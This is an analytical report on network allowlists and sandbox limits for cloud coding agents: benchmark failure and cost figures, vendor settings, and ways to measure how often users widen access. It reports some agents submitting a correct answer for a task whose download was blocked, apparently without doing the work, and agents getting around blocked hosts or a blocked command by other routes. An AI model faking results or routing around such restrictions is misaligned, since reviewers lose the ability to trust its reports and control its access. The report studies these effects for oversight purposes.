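### How often agents hit a blocked host

More than a third of the benchmark's official solutions needed an outside host. Under the strictest policy, 2,051 of 3,204 trials had complete logs, and the proxy refused at least one request in 500 of those (24%).

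| What blocked the agent | Trials affected | Total refusals | Average per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Missing administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Read-only files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Network refusals account for 90.5% of all refusals, but an estimated 62% of them were repeat attempts at a destination the proxy had already refused in the same trial. The most network refusals in a single trial was 171, and the most repeat attempts at a single destination was 86. The logs can't show whether the model chose to try again or a package manager retried automatically, as many do.

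Agents never retried an operation that failed because of read-only files or missing permissions. Those errors look final, whereas a 403 with no explanation can look like a temporary server fault. A proxy that gives a reason with each refusal, like the one Zarov and colleagues built, might therefore prevent some of these retries, but Boundary-Bench didn't test that.

The refusals were also concentrated in a few tasks. Of the 88 tasks with at least one complete log, 48 had five or fewer refusals of any kind across all their trials, while five accounted for more than half of all refusals. The task with the most refusals, building the graphics program POV-Ray, was impossible under the strictest policy anyway, because its instructions require installing the program in a read-only directory. So the average of 10.5 is a poor guide to a typical task.

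These counts are lower bounds. Long logs were more likely to be incomplete, and the logs don't show cases where an agent guesses that a host is blocked and never tries it.

### A blocked task that some agents passed anyway

Only one task was impossible because of the network restrictions alone. It asks the agent to download a dataset from Hugging Face and count its tokens. Hugging Face wasn't on the allowlist, and no allowed host had the exact file.

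Thirteen trials passed anyway. In one, the download returned a 403 and the log shows no successful download or counting, but the agent submitted the exact answer, 79586. The automatic check looked only for that number in the answer file. The model may have memorised the number from its training data, but the researchers couldn't establish where it came from.

A cloud agent that can't reach something it needs might also report a plausible result without doing the work. If a task depended on a blocked host, a reviewer should check the log for evidence that the agent got the data elsewhere.

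### What the policies cost in success

Seven tasks had no solution under the strictest policy. Six required writing to a read-only location, and the seventh was the Hugging Face task. The table shows how trials of the other 82 tasks ended.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Control | Non-root | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
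| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The full loss is 7.4 percentage points, of which 5.6 came from removing the agents' administrator rights while the network was still open. Adding the allowlist, the read-only disk and the tighter limits on rights lowered the score by only another 1.8 points. Four of the 12 pairs did slightly better on the full set under the strictest policy than at the non-root level, probably by chance.

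The allowlist may lower scores by more than 1.8 points, because the study removed administrator rights before it restricted the network. If a task needs both administrator rights and a blocked host, an agent may already fail it at the non-root level, and adding the allowlist then can't make the result any worse. The allowlist might have accounted for more of the loss if the researchers had restricted the network first. Measuring its effect would take a level that restricts only the network, which the study doesn't include.

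When the researchers audited the official solutions, they had to write new ones for 32 of the 82 tasks because the originals failed under the strictest policy. They attributed 15 of these failures only to the file and rights limits, six only to the network limits, and 11 to both. Some of the network failures were trivial. For example, one official solution tried to install standard Unix tools from Debian's servers, although the task could be solved without them.

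In another task, agents had to fit a statistical model using RStan, a package for the language R. In 31 of 36 trials, the proxy refused requests to the main servers of CRAN, R's package registry. The agents tried other mirrors until they found the package in an operating-system repository on the allowlist. Their statistical estimates were correct in all but two trials, but the success rate fell from 88.9% to zero. Each agent had installed the package where only its own script could find it, so the checks that opened a new R session couldn't load it.

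Some of the measured loss comes from the benchmark's checks. In one task, agents correctly built the database program SQLite in a folder they could write to, but the check covered only the usual system location. When the researchers extended it to both locations, success under the strictest policy rose from zero to 80.6%. Together with a smaller correction to another task, this change would recover about one point of the average loss across all 89 tasks.

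On those 89 tasks, including the impossible ones, every pair's success rate fell, with losses ranging from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the 82 solvable tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 13.5. With only three trials per task, small differences between models mean little.

Success fell mainly on tasks whose official solution no longer worked under the restrictions. On those 32 tasks, it went from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 where the official solution still worked, it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change the researchers couldn't distinguish from noise. The two groups were about equally hard under the control policy. Before restricting its agents, a team could run its normal install, build and tests under the planned allowlist. If those pass, routine work will probably go on much as before.

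### What the policies cost in money and time

All 12 pairs also cost more to run under the strictest policy. The increase ranged from 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167.3% for Grok 4.5, whose cost for one pass through the 89 tasks rose from about $46 to $123. Grok's success rate also fell the least, so it seems to have kept solving tasks by working longer. Luna's cost rose the least, but its success rate fell 18.0 points. Grok's cost still roughly doubled when it ran in Codex instead of Grok Build, which suggests the model is at least partly responsible for the increase.

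One pass through the benchmark cost an average of about $993 under the control policy, $1,123 without administrator rights and $1,325 under the strictest policy, summed over all 12 pairs. The more expensive models account for most of these totals, but ten of the 12 pairs cost more under the strictest policy than under the one before it. Most of the drop in success came with the removal of administrator rights, while most of the extra cost came with the addition of the allowlist and the read-only disk. This would make sense if agents can usually get around a blocked host but spend more money doing so.

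The researchers ran Luna on two tasks, 100 times each under the control policy and 100 times each under the strictest policy. When the task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler that has been mathematically proved correct, Luna's success rate stayed near 84% under the strictest policy, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. When the task was to build Caffe, an older machine-learning program, and train it on a set of images, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled.

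The researchers read all 200 logs from the strictest policy and attributed 97% of the effect to workarounds, in which agents abandoned the blocked route and built tools from source code or found substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a user pays for the workaround whether or not it succeeds. These two tasks were among those the policy affected most, and Luna's costs rose by only 16.0% across the whole benchmark.

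Workarounds also take time. When the same pair passed the same task under both policies, the run under the strictest policy took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens. On the 32 tasks whose official solution had failed, it took 36% longer and used 70% more tokens. Timeouts accounted for about 59% of the additional failures, so a time limit that works with an open network may be too short behind an allowlist. A long build from source could use up much of Copilot's 59-minute limit.

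Workarounds may also weaken security in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. If a strict allowlist blocks a project's official download site, an agent may fetch a less trustworthy copy from an allowed host, such as somebody's GitHub repository, and that copy could be out of date or altered. Reviewers should check where the agent got its files, particularly after a refused request.

Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They acknowledge that the results come from a single benchmark and that they measured the downsides of the restrictions but not how well they protect. Terminal-Bench tasks are less routine than most repository work, so the share of cloud sessions that hit a blocked host could be well below 24%. It could be higher in a company whose projects all use a private registry that nobody has added to the allowlist.

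### What Copilot reports about blocked requests

Copilot's firewall warnings could show how often blocks happen in ordinary work. As of July 2026, GitHub's *Customize the firewall* stated that Copilot puts the warning in the description of a new pull request or in a comment on an existing one. The warning includes the address and command, so a reviewer can tell whether the agent needed a package host that isn't on the allowlist or attempted a suspicious upload.

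A blocked download can be hard to recognize without the firewall warning. If an Android build can't download its main plugin, the build tool Gradle reports that it didn't find the plugin in any of its repositories, which could also mean a typo or a version that doesn't exist. GitHub's description mentions the warning only in pull requests, so if a session ends without a pull request, the user presumably has to look for the refusal in the session log.

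Nobody seems to have published a count of these warnings, though much of the data needed for one has been collected. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) gathered the descriptions and session records of 7,581 Copilot pull requests from 1,602 public repositories with at least 100 stars. Each pull request began with a developer assigning an issue to Copilot between August and November 2025. The session records include the commands Copilot ran and often their output, including errors.

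The study is about how developers and Copilot work together, so its main measures are follow-up requests, steps and time taken. Searching the same descriptions and comments for the standard warning would give a rough minimum for how often the firewall blocks Copilot. The search would miss requests that failed for other reasons, and repositories that had turned the firewall off would produce no warnings. The data also doesn't include private company projects, which are more likely to use internal registries.

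Developers sent Copilot no follow-up request in 58% of the pull requests, and they merged 62% of those. Sohail and colleagues don't say how many of these carried a firewall warning. But if a warning means that Copilot couldn't run the tests, someone has to notice it in the description before merging, because there is often no follow-up in which the problem would come up.

### Firewall logs from GitHub's agentic workflows

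GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) is another GitHub product that records blocked requests. A developer describes a recurring job, such as sorting new issues every morning, in a text file. gh-aw turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow that starts a coding agent on a schedule or after an event in the repository. It has its own firewall, configured separately from Copilot cloud agent's.

A developer can have gh-aw list the domains it blocked in a particular run. The illustrative sample output in GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* lists three refused requests to `registry.npmjs.org` and two to `pypi.org`, and suggests adding the groups of hosts for Node.js and Python. This shows that gh-aw can block even the main package registries until a developer adds them. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes the default setting as covering only basic infrastructure.

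A denial rate, the share of requests that a firewall refuses, would not be comparable between gh-aw and Copilot cloud agent. The same `npm install` could add several refusals to the gh-aw figure and none to Copilot's, because Copilot's recommended list includes npm. Retries also distort the rate, since a package manager that tries a blocked host five times adds five refusals for one missing host. The share of runs with at least one refusal and the number of different hosts refused would be easier to interpret.

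*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest public collection of gh-aw logs, could supply those figures. Khelifi and colleagues identified 25,014 workflows in 5,051 repositories and saved 562,877 sets of logs from runs between June 23 and September 21, 2026. GitHub deletes public logs after at most 90 days, so most of these would otherwise be lost. About 31.7% of the saved logs come from runs that GitHub recorded as failures, but Khelifi and colleagues caution that the agent didn't necessarily cause them. They don't report in how many runs the firewall blocked a request.

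A simple text search of run logs wouldn't give a reliable count of blocked requests. One run from Microsoft's .NET project logged a 403 error, the same code that a blocked host returned in Boundary-Bench, but this one came from a failed login to the model provider. The harness retried once and then ended the run. A search for "403" would wrongly count that error as a blocked request.

The logs also show agents responding to other kinds of refusal. In one run, a rule stopped the agent from using `cat` to publish its summary of an issue, so it published the summary another way. In another, a security filter withheld the text of the issue the agent was supposed to sort. The agent reported that it couldn't complete the task, using a tool that gh-aw provides for such reports.

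Boundary-Bench would have scored that second run as a failure, the same as an hour of fruitless rebuilding. But it wastes much less of a developer's time, because the agent reports the obstacle at once. Agents in the benchmark rarely stopped early even when the strictest policy blocked them, so a team that would rather hear about a missing host than have the agent try a workaround probably has to say so in the agent's instructions.

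## How users widen the limits, and how often

Users of Copilot, Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web can all widen the default network limits, allowing anything from one more host to the whole internet. For example, when Copilot reports in a pull request that its firewall blocked a package server, someone has to decide whether to allow that server next time. Nobody seems to have published how often users widen the limits. None of the vendor documents, surveys and repository studies discussed below gives a rate, though a vendor may have mentioned one somewhere less prominent, such as a conference talk.

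Jules, Cursor's cloud agents and Devin start with open access, so the question for them is how many users narrow it.

### From one URL to the whole internet

| Step | Copilot, August 2026 | Codex cloud, May 2026 | Claude Code on the web, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One URL | Add it to the custom allowlist | Not documented | Not documented |
| One domain | Add it to the custom allowlist | Turn internet access on, choose the "None" preset and add the domain | Add it under "Allowed domains" |
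| Preset list | Already on | Choose "Common dependencies" | Already on |
| Everything | Turn the firewall off | Choose "All (unrestricted)" | Choose "Full" |

Only GitHub documents a way to allow less than a whole domain, so a Codex or Claude Code user who needs one folder on a shared server has to allow access to the whole host.

OpenAI offers its three presets as alternatives in the same setting, so choosing "All (unrestricted)" takes no more effort than choosing "Common dependencies". Adding single domains takes more work because the user has to find out which ones the project needs. If an install contacts four unlisted hosts one after another, a user who adds only the host named in the latest error may need four attempts, while allowing all domains ends the errors at once. This probably leads some users to allow much more access than they need.

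In Claude Code's older "Custom" level, a user could allow every host by typing a bare `*` into the field meant for listing individual domains. Anthropic now shows such environments as "Full".

Claude Code users can also widen access without changing the network setting, because storing a network secret allows access to that secret's hosts. On Team and Enterprise plans, a member without an organisation admin role can add only one host per secret and cannot use wildcards.

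GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic describe no way in their network documentation to widen access for a single task or to give a new allowlist entry an expiry date. Changes apply to the repository or the environment and last until somebody reverses them. In Claude Code, a user can open the settings from a running session and add a host while the agent works, but every other session in that environment gets the host too. A user could keep a second environment with wider access and choose it only for tasks that need it.

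### Who can make the change

Repository administrators set Copilot's limits unless the organisation takes over. Organisation owners have had four controls for this since April 2026, but by default the decision stays with each repository's administrators.

- **Firewall:** on for every repository, off for every repository, or left to each one.
- **Recommended allowlist:** the same three choices.
- **Organisation allowlist:** entries that apply to every repository.
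- **Repository entries:** whether repository administrators may add their own, which they may by default.

Even if an owner locks the firewall on, repository administrators can still add domains unless the owner also switches off the fourth control. A Copilot allowlist entry covers subdomains, so one administrator could add `amazonaws.com` and give the agent network access to the storage of every Amazon cloud customer.

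The controls can also force a repository to be more open than its administrator wants. GitHub combines the organisation's allowlist entries with the repository's, and a repository administrator can't delete the organisation's. If the organisation's owner turns the firewall off everywhere, a single repository can't turn it back on.

Copilot code review, which comments on pull requests automatically, has its own section on the same settings page, so an owner who tightens the rules for the cloud agent has to tighten them separately for code review.

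Some repositories may still have the firewall off because an administrator disabled it during the 2025 preview. Before GitHub built the settings page, administrators controlled the firewall through GitHub Actions variables, and GitHub kept those values when it moved the controls.

A developer with write access can give Copilot a task but needs an administrator to change the firewall. A developer who can get a change merged can instead add a download to the setup steps, which run outside the firewall. This can meet the same need without an administrator changing any network setting, but it isn't widening in the sense used here because it doesn't let the agent contact a new host.

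In Codex cloud, users can't turn on internet access in their environments until a workspace administrator enables the "Allow Codex agent to access the internet" setting (OpenAI). After that, users can choose the dependency preset and add domains themselves.

Anthropic leaves most decisions about network access to individual users, who set the access level and allowed domains of their own environments. Owners set them for shared environments, and even people with the organisation's Admin role can't open that settings page. Members can see how a shared environment is configured but can't change it.

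Administrators can't extend the list for everyone, so if 200 engineers need the company's package registry, each has to add it to a personal environment or switch to a shared one that already includes it. An Owner can make the shared environment the organisation's default, but the default applies only to members who haven't picked another environment.

An Owner can also share their own environments with the whole organisation. The network setting is presumably shared too, so an Owner who chose Full for an experiment should change it before sharing.

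### OpenAI's policy for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's own employees use Codex. OpenAI's outbound network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some that the company doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires approval for any unfamiliar domain.

The published sample allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own subdomains, and denies `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Codex would already have to ask before contacting Pastebin, since it isn't on the allowlist, but the explicit denial prevents an employee from approving the request by mistake. The policy also restricts web search to OpenAI's stored results.

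An employee can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Both permissions expire, whereas a domain that a user adds to a Codex cloud environment stays there. OpenAI also uses an automatic reviewer, a second agent that looks at the planned action and its recent context and can approve going beyond the default without asking a person.

Administrators enforce these rules, and users can't override them. Business and Enterprise customers can enforce requirements in a similar way, and Codex fetches them when a user signs in (OpenAI).

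All of this applies to the desktop app, the command line and the editor extension, which run on the employee's computer. OpenAI doesn't describe how it configures its own cloud environments. The approval step wouldn't transfer easily to the cloud, because a cloud task often runs when nobody is there to answer. An automatic reviewer could answer instead, but an attacker who has misled the agent might be able to mislead the reviewer too.

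OpenAI uses Codex logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, and where the rollout needs tuning, but it gives no figures. Customers could collect their own, because Codex can export a record of each request that its local proxy allows or denies.

### Indirect evidence

Individual cases show that some users widen access or try to. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user had added `api.openai.com` to the dependency preset. In another thread, *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user who wanted full access reports that Codex could still reach only common package hosts. That user describes setting an environment variable, but OpenAI documents internet access as a choice in the environment's settings, so the wider access may never have taken effect.

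Forum threads like these come from people who tried to widen access and failed. People who widened it without trouble, or never wanted to, have little reason to post, so the threads can't show what share of users belongs to each group.

sofatutor's *GitHub Copilot Agent Environment Setup*, a page from a public software project, lists three additions to Copilot's allowlist: GitHub's documentation site, its API and `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which serves files from repositories. By the August 2026 rules, the third was already on the recommended list, and the second was probably among the hosts that Copilot can always reach. The project went to the trouble of widening its list and may have gained only the documentation site.

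In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) read and labelled the instructions in 288 gh-aw workflows and found rules about isolation in 40 of them (13.9%). One of these workflows, from Microsoft's .NET project, tells the agent not to make direct outbound web requests. The percentage doesn't measure how often users widen network limits.

The other 86.1% of workflows may also have had restricted networks, because the researchers labelled only the instructions and left out the configuration block at the top of each file, where developers set what the firewall allows. A workflow with a strict firewall wouldn't count if its instructions didn't mention it, and one with an open network would count if its instructions asked the agent to stay offline. The label also covers rules about files, permissions and read-only access, so fewer than 40 workflows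 may mention the network.

In the same study, 44.8% of the 8,575 changes developers made to their workflows affected only the configuration block. That share was 36.7% in the first month and 71.7% in the fourth. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues suggest that schedules, permissions and tool access may need adjusting even when the task stays the same. Developers could have made some of these edits to add hosts after a blocked run, but the study doesn't separate network entries from the rest.

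Studies of agent configuration files in public repositories have the same limitation. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 repositories and separated 2,660 "setups", which combine several kinds of agent configuration, from collections of reusable instructions. In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings approved a broad class of commands in advance, so the agent wouldn't have to ask for permission.

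These developers loosened command approval, not network access. The study has no category for allowlists, and its one rule about network traffic looked for ways a credential might leave through the network. That rule flagged six repositories, and all six were false alarms. Five were ordinary cases of sending a key to the service that issued it.

Collecting more configuration files wouldn't show how often users widen the limits either, because Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web store their network settings in environments on the vendor's service. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found configuration files for at least one of five coding tools in 4,738 of 36,710 repositories, but a repository can have a complete set of these files without any record of its cloud network policy.

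*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a sandbox for running coding agents on Macs, surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 35 had never used an isolation environment, and seven of the 35 said the sandboxing built into their agent was sufficient. These answers concern adding protection on one's own computer, so they don't show whether the same people had changed a cloud agent's allowlist.

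The default lists leave out most documentation, third-party APIs and private registries, so many teams will eventually want to reach a host that isn't listed. But the lists cover ordinary installs, and agents often work around a blocked host without asking for access. With Copilot, the developer who notices a blocked host may not be allowed to unblock it. This evidence is too weak to support even a rough estimate of how often users widen the limits.

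### How a study could measure it

A study would first have to decide what counts as widening. A Codex user who chooses "Common dependencies" has widened access, because the default is no network. A Copilot user who keeps the recommended allowlist hasn't changed anything, though the agent can reach broadly the same registries. A difference between the two rates would mostly reflect the defaults. A study would be more useful if it reported how many agents have no network, only a preset list, a list with extra hosts, or unrestricted access.

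The table gives the possible sources of data, with the group that each count should be divided by.

| Source | Denominator | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Old Copilot firewall variables in public files | Public repositories known to have used Copilot cloud agent | Too low |
| Vendors' own records of settings | Repositories or environments with a session in the past month | Too high for Copilot, too low for Claude Code |
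| Survey of people who can see the settings | Everyone invited who uses the product | Probably too low |
| Compiled gh-aw workflows | Distinct gh-aw workflows | Too high as a guide to Copilot |
| gh-aw run logs | gh-aw workflows with saved logs | Probably too high for gh-aw as a whole |

#### Old variables in public files

During the 2025 preview, GitHub documented three variables for Copilot's firewall, and a search would have to treat each one differently.

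- `COPILOT_AGENT_FIREWALL_ALLOW_LIST_ADDITIONS` adds hosts to the default list.
- `COPILOT_AGENT_FIREWALL_ALLOW_LIST` replaces the default list. GitHub's example allows only two internal package servers, which makes the policy narrower.
- `COPILOT_AGENT_FIREWALL_ENABLED`, when set to `false`, turns the firewall off.

Administrators normally stored these values in the repository's settings, where outsiders can't see them. Some developers wrote them into `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which defines Copilot's setup steps and which anyone can read in a public repository. GitHub's instructions mention only the settings, so a researcher would need to test whether a value in the file changed the firewall.

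The simplest denominator, every public repository that has this file, is a poor one. GitHub also uses the file for Copilot code review by default, so having it doesn't prove that a repository uses the cloud agent. Teams that write a setup file have also already chosen to customise Copilot, so they are probably more likely to have changed the firewall.

A better starting point would be the 1,602 public repositories in which Sohail and colleagues found pull requests by Copilot, because all of them are known to have used the agent. If 10% had a visible variable that widens the limits, the margin of sampling error would be only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

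Settings that aren't recorded in the files would cause a much larger error. Those pull requests began between August and November 2025, after GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) had introduced the settings page. The count would miss any access widened there, so it would be a minimum.

Firewall warnings could set a maximum for the share of repositories that turn the firewall off, because a warning on Copilot's pull request shows that the firewall was on at that moment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 of the 1,602 repositories had a file that turned the firewall off and 300 others had a warning. The share with the firewall off would then be between 2.5% (40/1,602) and 81% (1,302/1,602). This range is too wide to be much use, and researchers could narrow it only by finding out about the 1,262 repositories with neither the file nor a warning.

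#### Settings that outsiders can't see

GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic could use their own databases to measure how often users widen the limits, including in private company projects that a search of public files can't reach. Each vendor should count only repositories or environments with recent sessions, because abandoned test environments are poor evidence of current use. A second figure weighted by sessions would show whether the busiest agents have wider access.

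Even complete records can be misleading. Counting every disabled Copilot firewall would overstate how many agents have open access, since organisations that run Copilot on their own machines have to turn the firewall off and may filter the traffic themselves. For Claude Code, counting only access levels would miss the hosts that users open by storing network secrets.

Without the vendor's help, a researcher could estimate how often users widen the policy by checking which hosts Copilot reached in Sohail and colleagues' session records. If a shell command downloaded a file from a host that wasn't on the recommended list that day, someone had probably widened the policy. The researcher would count the repositories with such a download and divide by the number where the agent tried at least one unlisted host. The result would be too high for Copilot users in general, since teams that need unlisted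 hosts have the most reason to allow them.

A survey could ask repository administrators to open the settings page and report the current settings, which would be more reliable than asking them to remember. It would need to be larger than the one in *SideKernel*, where 23 people used Copilot's agent mode or chat. With 23 answers, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 385 answers from a random sample. People who agree to answer questions about agent security probably care about it more than most, and some may not want to admit that they turned a safeguard off, so the survey would probably underestimate how many people do.

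#### gh-aw workflows and logs

gh-aw offers the most public evidence because developers keep its configuration in the repository. If the compiled workflow files in GH-AWTrace, the dataset that Khelifi and colleagues built, list the allowed hosts, a program could compare each list with gh-aw's default. A pilot study should check this first, and could read the developers' original files if the compiled ones aren't enough.

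The count would need to allow for copying. The search behind the dataset included forks (copies of other repositories). In the separate study of how developers write workflows, 108 of 365 projects (29.6%) used at least one workflow sourced from another repository. If one maintainer adds a host to a shared source, the change can appear in many projects. A study of users' decisions should count that change once, while a study of how many projects are exposed should count every copy.

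The choice of denominator can change the measured rate several-fold. Kapner and colleagues found broad command approvals in 2.5% of all setups but in 12.6% of the 533 that had any settings or hooks. A gh-aw study should likewise report rates both for all workflows and for those whose developers wrote a network section.

Kapner and colleagues also had to drop 62 findings after they learned that Claude Code doesn't treat a certain permission as broadly as they had assumed. Two of their programs had given the same wrong result. The same kind of error is easy to make with allowlists, because a plain domain covers subdomains in some products and only one host in others.

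Because gh-aw's default is so much narrower than Copilot's, a rate from gh-aw would almost certainly be too high as an estimate for Copilot.

The run logs could show whether developers widen access because of a blocked request, which the configuration can't show. Only 6,040 of the 25,014 workflows (24%) have saved logs with any content, and 79% of those workflows ran on a schedule at least once. The study should count workflows rather than logs, because 59 workflows, all started by one type of pull request event, produced 13% of the logs.

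For each workflow with a refused request, a researcher could check whether a later version of the file allows the refused host. Khelifi and colleagues saved only one version of each compiled file, which may not be the one a given run used. They also kept the identifier of each run's commit, so the right version can often be recovered. They point to another dataset, GHAW-H, that links the developers' original files to the compiled ones over time.

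This would give the share of workflows that were widened after a refusal, within a window of at most 90 days. It would miss developers who added the host later, and those who allowed the right hosts before the first run and so never saw a refusal. It would also count hosts a developer had already planned to add. Reading the commit messages for a sample of the changes would help separate these planned additions from responses to a block.
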